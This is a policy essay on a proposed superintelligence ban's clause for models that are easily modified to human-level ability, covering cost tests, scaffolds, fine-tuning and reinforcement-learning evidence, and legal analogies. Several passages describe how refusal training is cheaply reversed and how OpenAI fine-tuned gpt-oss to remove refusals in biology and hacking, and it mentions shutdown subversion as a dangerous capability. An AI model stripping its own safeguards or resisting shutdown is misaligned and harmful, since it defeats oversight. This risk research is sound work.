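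A better rule would treat the people and the model separately. A court could judge the developer by the methods experts knew at the time of release. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could announce that a model had become easy to convert and give people a few months to delete it. This would protect those who acted in good faith, but it would not recover every copy, and the people who ignored the notice might be the ones the sponsors worry about most.

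The bill would "criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do", according to the headline of Reason's article on it. How far this complaint applies to the modification clause also depends on the choice of date. If the law judges a model by the methods available at its release, it bans the model for what someone could do with it that day. The complaint is much stronger if a model's legality depends on methods that people invent later.

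### The blank server

With enough money, someone could "modify" an empty computer into a superintelligence by training one on it. Executive Order 14110 avoided this absurd result by covering only trained models with tens of billions of parameters. The summary's term "artificial intelligence system" excludes an empty server but includes a spam filter, which its owner could "modify" by deleting it and installing something far more capable.

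To exclude such cases, a drafter can compare the cost of converting a system with the cost of building from nothing. Call the second cost c₀ and define

q(S) = c(S, a, t) / c₀.

If building a superintelligence from nothing costs $200 million and converting a model into one costs $50,000, then q is 50,000 / 200,000,000, or 0.00025. For the blank server q is 1, and for the spam filter it is very close to 1, because the filter contributes almost nothing. A law could count a model as easily modified only if q is below some small figure, such as 0.001.

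A law needs both a dollar budget and a ratio. The dollar cost shows how many people could afford the last step, and the ratio shows how much of the work the original developer has already done. If a superintelligence cost $10 billion to build, a ratio of 0.001 alone would count a $10 million modification as easy, though few people would call it that. If the cost of building one from nothing fell to $50,000, a dollar budget alone would cover every server in the country, even those with no model on them.

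The ratio would also change the result in the example of the aging model. Its last step cost $20 million at release, a tenth of the $200 million needed to build from scratch. If both costs fall by a factor of four each year, the ratio stays at 0.1 and the model remains legal unless some method makes modification cheaper relative to building. Developers would welcome the certainty, but the public would be less safe because more people could afford the last step each year.

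Open-weight models complicate the calculation of c₀. If anyone can download a model that needs only $50,000 of further work to exceed the threshold, someone with a blank server can exceed it for $50,000 too. If that counts as building from nothing, c₀ is also $50,000, so q is 1 for the downloaded model and the ban would not cover the most dangerous model available. c₀ therefore has to be calculated as if no trained models were available.

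The same assumption has to apply to the modification. Otherwise the owner of the spam filter could replace it with the downloaded model, and the filter would count as needing only $50,000 of modification to become superintelligent. But excluding all other models would go too far, because many realistic modifications use them. The speech-recognition software that would let Fable 5.2 handle sound contains a trained model, and developers often fine-tune one model on text that another has written. A workable rule might allow added models as long as they could not get near the threshold without the original, although expert witnesses could argue for a long time about whether a particular addition met that condition.

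### Easy steps that add up

Suppose a model is 20 improvements away from the threshold. Each improvement is easy and costs $50,000, but all 20 together cost $1 million. One could argue that the model is banned after 19 improvements because it is one easy step from superintelligence, and that it is banned after 18 because it is one easy step from a banned model. Continued backward, this reasoning would ban the original model and eventually systems as simple as a spam filter.

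The summary's wording rules out this argument. A system has to be easy to modify to exhibit the listed *capabilities*. The model after 19 steps is banned but doesn't have them, so the easy change must lead all the way to the human level. If the $50,000 budget applies to the total cost of getting there, the ban covers the model after 19 steps but none of the earlier ones.

That answer is logical but leaves a practical gap when strangers build on one another's work. Twenty people could each spend $50,000, which is within the budget, and post the improved weights for the next person. The original developer's model would be $1 million from the threshold and therefore legal. The nineteenth person's model would be one step short of the threshold and therefore banned, though that person would have done only a twentieth of the work and perhaps not known how close the model was.

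A drafter could raise the budget to $1 million, but that would also ban models that no small group could convert. Another option is to add up the spending of people who act together. This would cover a company that split its project among subsidiaries, but not strangers who share files online and have no plan. Covering them would require forecasting what a whole community of users is likely to do with a model, which is harder than pricing a single change.

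### The same model, open or behind an interface

Suppose two companies own identical models, each of which could be modified to exceed the threshold for $50,000. One company releases the weights, while the other keeps them and sells access through an interface. If a model counts as easily modified when its developer could make it exceed the threshold for $50,000 or less, the ban covers both models, because either company could make the change itself.

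If the test for deployment uses the recipients' costs, releasing the open weights would be illegal, because anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model. (S. 2938 explicitly counts an open-source release as deployment.) Customers of the other company can only build scaffolds around its model, so selling access would be legal if no affordable scaffold reaches the threshold. The case is less clear if the company lets customers fine-tune the model through the interface. They can then alter the weights without holding them, but the company can inspect the training examples and refuse suspicious ones.

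The modification clause would therefore restrict open-weight developers well before it restricted their closed competitors. Supporters can argue that a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them, whereas a company can cut off access to a closed model. A critic might reply that the law would leave the most capable legal models with a few large companies. The supporters' argument also assumes that the closed company keeps its weights secure, since anyone with a stolen copy could modify it as easily as an open model. If the chance of theft were 2% each year, the chance of a theft within five years would be 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10%.

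### A base model

A base model is one that has finished its first long training run but has had no post-training. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. It would do badly on many tests of professional work and so would not "exhibit" human-level performance, though its weights already contain much of the necessary knowledge.

The case for a modification clause is strongest for base models. Without one, a company could release a base model that scores below the capability thresholds and let others do the post-training that raises it above them. Executive Order 14110 seems well suited to base models, since "trained on broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision" describe how developers make them.

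Whether post-training is easy depends on how much of it the model needs. Suppose the initial training run costs $150 million. If $10,000 of fine-tuning on good answers is enough to reach the threshold, the base model is already superintelligent under the clause. If the model needs $50 million of reinforcement learning, a quarter of the $200 million total, it is not. The developer may not know which is true until it tries post-training, and could then find that it has had a banned system for weeks.

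Training software also saves copies of an unfinished model at regular intervals. Finishing a run that is 99.9% complete takes only a thousandth of the total compute, so a late copy might also count as easy to modify. A developer has to decide before starting a run whether it is likely to cross the threshold, and treating the last thousandth of the run as illegal barely affects that decision.

### Many copies working together

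Suppose one copy of a model falls short of the human level, but 1,000 copies that divide up the work and check one another's answers would reach it. Copying a model doesn't change its weights, so on a narrow reading it isn't a modification. But someone usually has to write software to coordinate the copies, and that software is a scaffold. The definition of an AI system in S. 2938, "a particular model, program, or tool", allows both views, since the copies all run one model while the coordinating software is a separate program.

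The result then depends on whether the budget covers running the copies. Suppose the coordinating software costs $20,000 to write and each of 1,000 copies costs $3 an hour to run. If only the software counts, the change is easy under a $50,000 budget. If running costs count too, the total is $50,000 for a ten-hour job and more than $26 million for a full year. Ignoring running costs would mean judging every model by the largest group of copies anyone could imagine, but a law that included them would have to specify how long the copies run.

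Sometimes the model can organise the copies itself, as Fable 5.2 did when it designed an operating system. If a user can get the same result just by asking, the system already exhibits the ability and the modification clause is unnecessary. A company that provides the model through an interface can still limit how many copies a customer runs at once, but nobody can set such a limit for a model whose weights are public.

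### A capability that someone has removed

The sponsors want the new department to supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Tom's Guide reports that the introduced bill would also let the department order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative. A modification clause complicates removal, because a capability still counts if it can easily be restored.

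Suppose a model exceeds people in six of ten domains, and its developer removes one ability so that it no longer exceeds them in "most". The cost of undoing the removal depends on the method:

- A filter outside the model blocks certain requests. The developer can switch it off for nothing.
- The developer trains the model to refuse. Someone with the weights can reverse this with $500 of fine-tuning.
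- The developer trains the model until it seems to have lost the ability altogether. Relearning costs $20,000.
- The developer leaves the relevant material out of the original training. Teaching the ability from the beginning costs $5 million.

With a budget of $50,000, only the last method takes the model out of the ban. Real costs could be very different and would vary with the ability and the model. Still, the example shows why a tester who confirms that a model can no longer do something should also try to bring the ability back. The developer would also have to delete its copies of the original weights, since restoring a backup is cheaper than any kind of training.

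Executive Order 14110's sentence about safeguards would cover the filter, and probably the trained refusals, because in both cases the model keeps the ability and the safeguard only hinders its use. It would not clearly cover a model that had actually lost the ability, so a law needs the modification clause for that case.

In the summary of 3 September, however, the modification clause applies only to the comparison with humans. The disempowerment clause refers to systems that "have sufficient capabilities" to take power and does not mention modification. A developer could therefore remove one essential skill from such a system, such as the ability to break into government networks, and argue that the disempowerment clause no longer applied, even if anyone could restore the skill for $500. A court might rule that a system still "has" a capability that is so easy to recover. The sponsors could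 avoid the argument by applying the modification clause to both halves of the definition.

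## How much capability small modifications add

A modification clause would cover many systems only if easy changes can add a lot to what a model can do. Researchers have measured the effect of better software around a model, further training of its weights, and more running time for each question. Most report a gain on one or two kinds of task, but under the summary of 3 September, the modified system must reach the human level across a broad range of domains or tasks.

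### One model in two harnesses

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games without instructions. The same model's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must send it whatever it needs from earlier in the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses older material when a conversation grows long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

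| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
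| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. At low effort, it raised the score by 80 points. The change needs no training, and any developer can use the features involved, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The change would count as an easy modification under almost any budget.

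Switching harnesses less clearly counts as modifying Astra. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the foundation's official harness held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Enabling retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

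OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On this view, Astra as sold already performs at the level of the higher score, and the Standard harness reduces its performance. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the foundation's own runs of Astra support OpenAI's point. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

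ARC Prize concludes that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. The foundation will publish both results from now on, but a statute has to use one of them as its baseline. If "exhibits" includes the software that a developer normally supplies, Astra needs no modification to reach 99.9%. If it refers to the model in a minimal harness, that score counts only if the modification clause covers it.

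The choice of harness also affects how much of the improvement is attributed to the model. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the foundation's unpublished games and Astra, a newer model, scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The adapter then added another 37 points.

### Scaffolds with memory and tools

The ARC Prize comparison can't separate the effects of OpenAI's features because they changed together. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, ran a more controlled experiment. They took ordinary coding agents (models that can run programs and edit files) and added a log of every move, plan and result, which the agents could search with code at any time. The instructions took about 30 lines, while a rival harness needed about 600.

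The researchers compared each agent with and without the log on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points, depending on the model, and 18.0 on average. They also tried NetHack, a long dungeon game with permanent death, and let the agent keep its log through five games in a row. Scores there were up to 2.2 times as high with the log as without it.

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. A log file is a crude substitute for lasting memory, but in these results it let an agent use what had happened thousands of moves earlier. The gains were clearest in games where the current board does not reveal the rules, as one would expect if memory was the obstacle. The log should help much less when a model fails because it lacks knowledge or judgment.

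The experiment also shows that it is easy to overstate a scaffold's effect. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but the log accounts for at most 21 points of that gap. The rest comes from other differences, such as the coding tools that the plain agent already had and the easier public games.

In a similar comparison by NVIDIA, its agent system, AVO, completed all 183 levels of the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for the model. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and test conditions.

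A scaffold can also greatly improve a model's score on one task and make no difference on another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with only three public games to work from. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

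The foundation also released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying what human players did. Adding it to a weak model would, on a literal reading, count as modifying the model to exhibit perfect performance. A regulator could prevent this by testing modified systems only on tasks that the people who modified them had never seen.

Some scaffolds are more general than this. NVIDIA's engineers had earlier used AVO to speed up code for graphics chips, and over seven days it produced routines up to 10.5% faster than one of the best existing versions. The same agent therefore did well in two very different fields. But NVIDIA didn't compare the chip routines with what the same model could write without AVO, so the result doesn't show how much the scaffold added there.

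How much a scaffold achieves depends on the model inside it. NVIDIA reports that another of its agents, NOOA, scored 50.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, at less than $20 a game. Its memory added 11.8 points compared with keeping notes in files. If these self-reported figures are right, a scaffold that leaves one model below a threshold could put the next model above it, so a regulator would have to repeat the test for each new model.

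Scaffolds also change faster than models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) finds that developers revise the scaffolds of coding agents far more often than they retrain models, and that an update can fundamentally alter how an agent behaves. A scaffold update could therefore push a product past a capability threshold without any change to the model. The best scaffolding ideas tend to be built into models later. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first produced by prompting and OpenAI later built into its o1 model.

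### Measuring a gain in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test may be very different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computing C improves its score after some change, and an unchanged model would have needed computing C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

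CEG = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means the change improved performance on that test as much as five times the original training would have. The researchers calculated gains for more than a dozen techniques from other people's published results. Most gains were above 5, and several were above 20.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
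| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training it on a larger model's detailed explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |
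| Training it to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | unchanged |

The paper cites an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. These figures exclude engineers' pay, which could easily exceed them. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but trust the overall pattern.

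This unit doesn't show how many abilities a technique improves, which matters most for the clause. Five times as much training usually improves a model at nearly everything, while a technique with a gain of 5 may improve it at only one thing. Instruction training is the extreme case, because it makes a model far better at following instructions but no better on many other tests. The gain also doesn't show how far a model is from the human level. A gain of 20 would push a model over the threshold if it were just below, but not if it were far below.

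Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with precautions beginning below the dangerous level of ability. Suppose a model needs 10^27 operations of training to match people in some domain, and small modifications help as much as a 20-fold increase in training. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could then be modified to reach that level. If the modifications helped only as much as a 5-fold increase, the model would need 2 × 10^26 operations. The estimates from 2023 are too rough to choose between these two thresholds, and they don't show how much several techniques add when combined.

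### A thousand examples

In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues reported in *s1* that they had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that had already had ordinary post-training. They trained it on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long worked solution written by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $20.

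The researchers then made the model reason for longer. When it was about to finish, their program prevented it from stopping and added the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With extra thinking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
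| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fine-tuning took the model from 8 correct answers to 15, and the extra thinking added 2 more. The modifications were very cheap and produced a large gain, but the model still scored below human experts on the science test, the only test with a reported human score. Experts with PhDs in the relevant fields averaged 69.7%, and the modifications closed about half the gap between the original model and them.

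The $20 also doesn't cover most of the work. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, had the Google model answer each one, and selected the best thousand for quality, difficulty and variety. When they chose a thousand by simpler methods, results on AIME were about 30% worse on average. Since the team has published its data and code, this work counts only if the modification budget includes the search for a method.

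Their grader judged only 53.6% of the worked solutions to be correct. A model can't have learned much reliable mathematics from answers that were wrong nearly half the time. More likely, it learned to work at length and check itself, using knowledge it already had.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

Reinforcement learning can produce larger gains. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model to create R1-Zero. The model attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and the training rewarded correct answers without prescribing how to reason. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. R1-Zero also began to write much longer solutions and reconsider its steps.

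For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the training program compared them. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, the program computed

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and made attempts with a positive A_i more likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the comparison gives the program nothing to reinforce. (DeepSeek also rewarded proper formatting, which doesn't help with finding the answer.)

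A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has only a 0.16% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. The method can therefore make occasional successes frequent, but it is poor at teaching a model something it almost never does, unless easier problems lead up to it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that, at present, reinforcement learning only makes models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. It compares base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and the trained model on 60%. With 256 attempts, the base model also has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once. The paper finds that all the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models. It also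 finds that training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, excluding some that the base model could occasionally solve.

The more recent *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an exception. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learns. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from three families. Pass@256 is only a stand-in for what a model can do, since a model that fails 256 times might succeed on the thousandth attempt. But the two papers are reasonably consistent if reinforcement learning alone mostly brings out abilities a model already has, while a teacher can add new ones.

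Whether training brings out abilities a base model already has or adds new ones affects how a modification clause would be applied. If training only brings out existing abilities, a regulator can estimate the model's potential before the training is done, by giving it hundreds of attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check. If training adds abilities, repeated attempts will miss them, and how easily the model can be modified depends on who has a suitable teacher.

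The teacher's capability matters for a model just below the threshold. The s1 model scored 56.7% on AIME, close to but below the 60.0% of the Google model that generated its training examples. If a teacher has to be above the threshold to lift a student above it, the ban would already cover the teacher. A developer might get around this by using several specialist teachers, each of which exceeds people in one field but remains legal because it is narrow. A single student trained by all of them might then exceed people in enough fields to meet the definition. None of these papers tried this approach.

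Reinforcement learning of this kind also takes much more training than fine-tuning on a thousand examples. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. It was still limited at writing and general questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek needed several more stages of training, with different data and rewards, to produce the general assistant R1.

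### More running time for each question

Letting a model run longer doesn't change its weights and often doesn't change its software. A user may only have to select a higher effort setting. The gains are uneven. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but 35.2% with no reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference because every score was close to the ceiling.

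For s1, the benefit of extra thinking levelled off after about six extensions, and further extensions could send the model into repetitive loops. The researchers also gave the original model up to 64 attempts at each question and took the most common answer, but it still scored below the fine-tuned model. The same technique did raise R1-Zero's AIME score, from 77.9% to 86.7%.

More running time seems to help most when a model can work out the answer by reasoning, which it can't do for a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases its conclusion on tests of 14 models with different amounts of reasoning. The gains from extra time would therefore be smaller on a list of domains that included much medicine, law or history than on a list of mathematics and puzzles.

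### Removing refusals and adding ability

OpenAI has come closest to measuring how much capability outsiders could add to a model. In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers trained their own copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who could spend perhaps several million dollars on computing, and who could retrain the model but could not have built it. This is in effect a budget for modification, though far larger than most people would expect an easy modification to need.

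The study distinguishes between removing a model's refusals and adding to its capabilities, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The researchers found that further training could bring refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. On a test of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Much of the knowledge was already in the released model, so the difference between the two scores overstates how much knowledge the retraining added.

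Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Finding errors in laboratory procedures is a better test of added ability, because refusals were not a significant obstacle there. The researchers made training data for that skill, but the model still fell short of the experts.

The effect of modification on capability is even clearer in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss never refused the tasks to begin with. After training on 264 hacking challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where a system has to chain many steps together, it scored zero unless it received hints. Other approaches, including different training examples and a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps, added no more than four points. The researchers estimated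 that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising ideas, and had little to do with hacking. The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before the study began, which probably explains why further reinforcement learning achieved so little. A base model with no post-training would have had much more to gain. How easily someone can improve a model therefore depends partly on how much post-training its developer has already done.

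An internal OpenAI safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)). OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited. Scaffolds are better in 2026, so the same model might do more today. Still, the result is good evidence that a few million dollars will not always turn a capable model into a much more capable one.

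Refusals matter less when comparing models with humans than when assessing weapons capabilities. Models rarely refuse to do accounts, translate contracts or write software, so removing refusals would change their scores in only a few domains, though those domains could be important under the disempowerment clause.

### Models that resist modification

A developer can also try to make a model harder to modify by leaving dangerous material out of its original training data. OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous text and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the biology cuts. The two did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have made little difference.

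*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes small models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of it, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not harm their other abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when it was given to them, for example through a search tool, so a scaffold can supply knowledge that is hard to restore to the weights.

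Filtering training data works for biological threats because the knowledge is specialised and a useful model can do without it. It would not work for keeping a model permanently below the human level in law, medicine, programming and accounting, because the developer would have to remove most of what makes the model worth buying.

### Whether a cheap change can lift many domains at once

No cheap change in these experiments took a model from below human level to above it across a broad range of domains. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 were close to large enough, but they cover one kind of puzzle. The s1 experiments covered mathematics and science, and OpenAI's covered biology and hacking. The broadest gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues came from step-by-step reasoning and from a larger model's explanations. Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning standard in their products, so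 it is no longer a new improvement that someone could add to a current model.

The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that no such change exists, because these researchers weren't looking for one. A direct test would measure one model's performance across a list of domains with human scores, before and after a change made on a fixed budget. The test would have to use the same modified system in every domain, because ten versions of a model, each fine-tuned for a different field, would not show that one system could do all ten.

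Better memory is the most plausible candidate for a small modification that helps in many domains. Current systems do well on many short office tasks but complete few whole freelance projects. If they fail because they lose track of earlier work, a single improvement in how a scaffold stores and retrieves that work could help with architecture as much as with bookkeeping. The settings that raised Astra's score were not designed for puzzles, which is some reason to expect them to help elsewhere. But Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models' basic skills, and gpt-oss still mismanaged its time after training that few outsiders could afford. Running the same model on the Remote Labor Index with and without a searchable log would be a cheap way to test which explanation is closer to the truth.

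## Conversion clauses in other laws, and whether a court could apply this one

No experiment has yet taken a model past the human level in many domains with one inexpensive change, so a court would have little direct evidence about what the modification clause covers. It could get some guidance from several other laws that deal with things that are lawful as they stand but close to something forbidden, including American gun law, which has a clause very similar to this one.

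### Gun kits

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers working guns and any weapon that "may readily be converted" into one that fires, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. VanDerStok et al* (2025). The Act gives starter guns, which fire blanks at races, as an example. Licensed manufacturers must put a serial number on every firearm, and licensed sellers must keep records and check buyers' backgrounds.

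Some companies sold kits of parts instead, often with an unfinished frame or receiver (the main structural part of a gun) for the customer to complete at home. The finished guns had no serial numbers, so people called them ghost guns. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that applied the Act to such kits.

ATF's ghost gun rule defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The conversion doesn't have to be the quickest or easiest possible. ATF considers eight factors, none with a numerical threshold: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, scope (how much of the object has to change) and feasibility (whether the change would ruin it).

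The rule also excludes raw materials. An unformed block of metal is not a firearm, even though a machinist could make one from it, because nobody could identify the block as an unfinished gun part. An AI law could similarly exclude the blank server, because modifying it into a superintelligence would mean building one.

Gun manufacturers challenged the rule, arguing that it went further than the Act. Two lower courts agreed with them, but in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion first considered whether an unfinished kit is a "weapon" at all. He called "weapon" an artifact noun, a word for something people make, usually for a particular function. Such a word can cover an unfinished object if its intended function is obvious, as with a kit called "Buy Build Shoot".

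Gorsuch then considered whether customers could "readily" convert the kit. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools and YouTube videos, according to the ABA Journal. Gorsuch found that the kit needed "no more time, effort, expertise, or specialized tools" than the starter gun that the Act mentions, SCOTUSblog reported.

The companies had challenged the rule as a whole, so the Court only had to find that some kits fell under the Act. It left harder kits for later cases. The decision establishes that a 21-minute job with ordinary tools is easy enough, but it doesn't set a maximum time.

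An AI developer would gain little by arguing that an unfinished product isn't yet a product, because a language model that falls short of the human level is already an "artificial intelligence system". The first part of the Court's reasoning would therefore rarely be in dispute. The second part would be harder to apply, because the summary of 3 September gives courts no example like the starter gun.

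In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the Act mentions conversion when it defines a firearm but not when it refers to a "frame or receiver", and concluded that that phrase excludes unfinished parts. The summary's disempowerment clause doesn't mention modification either, so Thomas's reasoning would help a developer who had removed one skill that anyone could easily restore.

The majority still read "frame or receiver" to include some unfinished parts, because the serial-number requirement would make little sense if it applied only to finished ones. A court might similarly refuse to let a $500 change defeat the disempowerment clause.

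### Whose effort counts

ATF's test used a beginner, which makes sense when the worry is that people who couldn't pass a background check will buy the kit. In disability law, by contrast, a federal accessibility guideline of 1998, reposted as Corada's *readily achievable*, defines that phrase as "easily accomplishable and able to be carried out without much difficulty or expense". Whether a change qualifies depends partly on the manufacturer's own resources, and on a parent company's money if the manufacturer can use it, so a change can be "readily achievable" for a large manufacturer but not for a small one.

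Asking more of rich companies is fair when the result is a more accessible telephone, but in a ban it could make the same model illegal at a rich laboratory and legal at a poor one. The beginner's test is much better suited to the public release of a model, but it would cover very few models if a beginner means someone who has never trained one. A better equivalent might be a competent programmer who has rented some chips and is following a public guide.

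### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, measures how close each kind of nuclear material is to a weapon by estimating how long a country would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. This would take days for plutonium metal, weeks for pure plutonium oxide and months for the plutonium in spent reactor fuel. The estimates assume that the country already has the necessary plants and has practised the process. In the formal modification clause, this is equivalent to assuming that *a*, the person making the change, is a well-prepared government.

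The IAEA uses these conversion times to decide how quickly its inspectors need to detect missing material. It doesn't forbid reactor fuel, even though someone could turn it into a weapon in a few months.

An AI regulator could copy this approach. A model that a leading laboratory could modify to exceed the threshold within days might have to stay under guard, while one that would take a year might need only occasional inspections. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would already "monitor frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle", so it could sort models this way without any change to its role. Errors would also have less serious consequences. A model in the wrong category would get too many inspections or too few, whereas an error under the modification clause could lead to dissolving a company or allowing a superintelligence.

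The comparison has limits. Nuclear material is heavy and scarce, and inspectors can weigh it, but a thief can copy a model's file without removing anything, so the owner's copy would still be there at the next inspection. Once a developer has released the weights, guarding them serves no useful purpose. The conversion times for nuclear material also rest on decades of experience making bombs, and nobody has comparable experience making a superintelligence.

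### Rules for modified AI models

Some AI laws already cover modified models, mostly to determine who must write reports. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this reportedly happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25.

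That threshold is far too high for a modification clause. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, so even a technique that greatly improved a model would use less than a thirtieth of the computing needed to meet the threshold. The European rule measures how much work someone has done on a model, which is reasonable for deciding who should document it, but a ban has to be based on what the work achieves.

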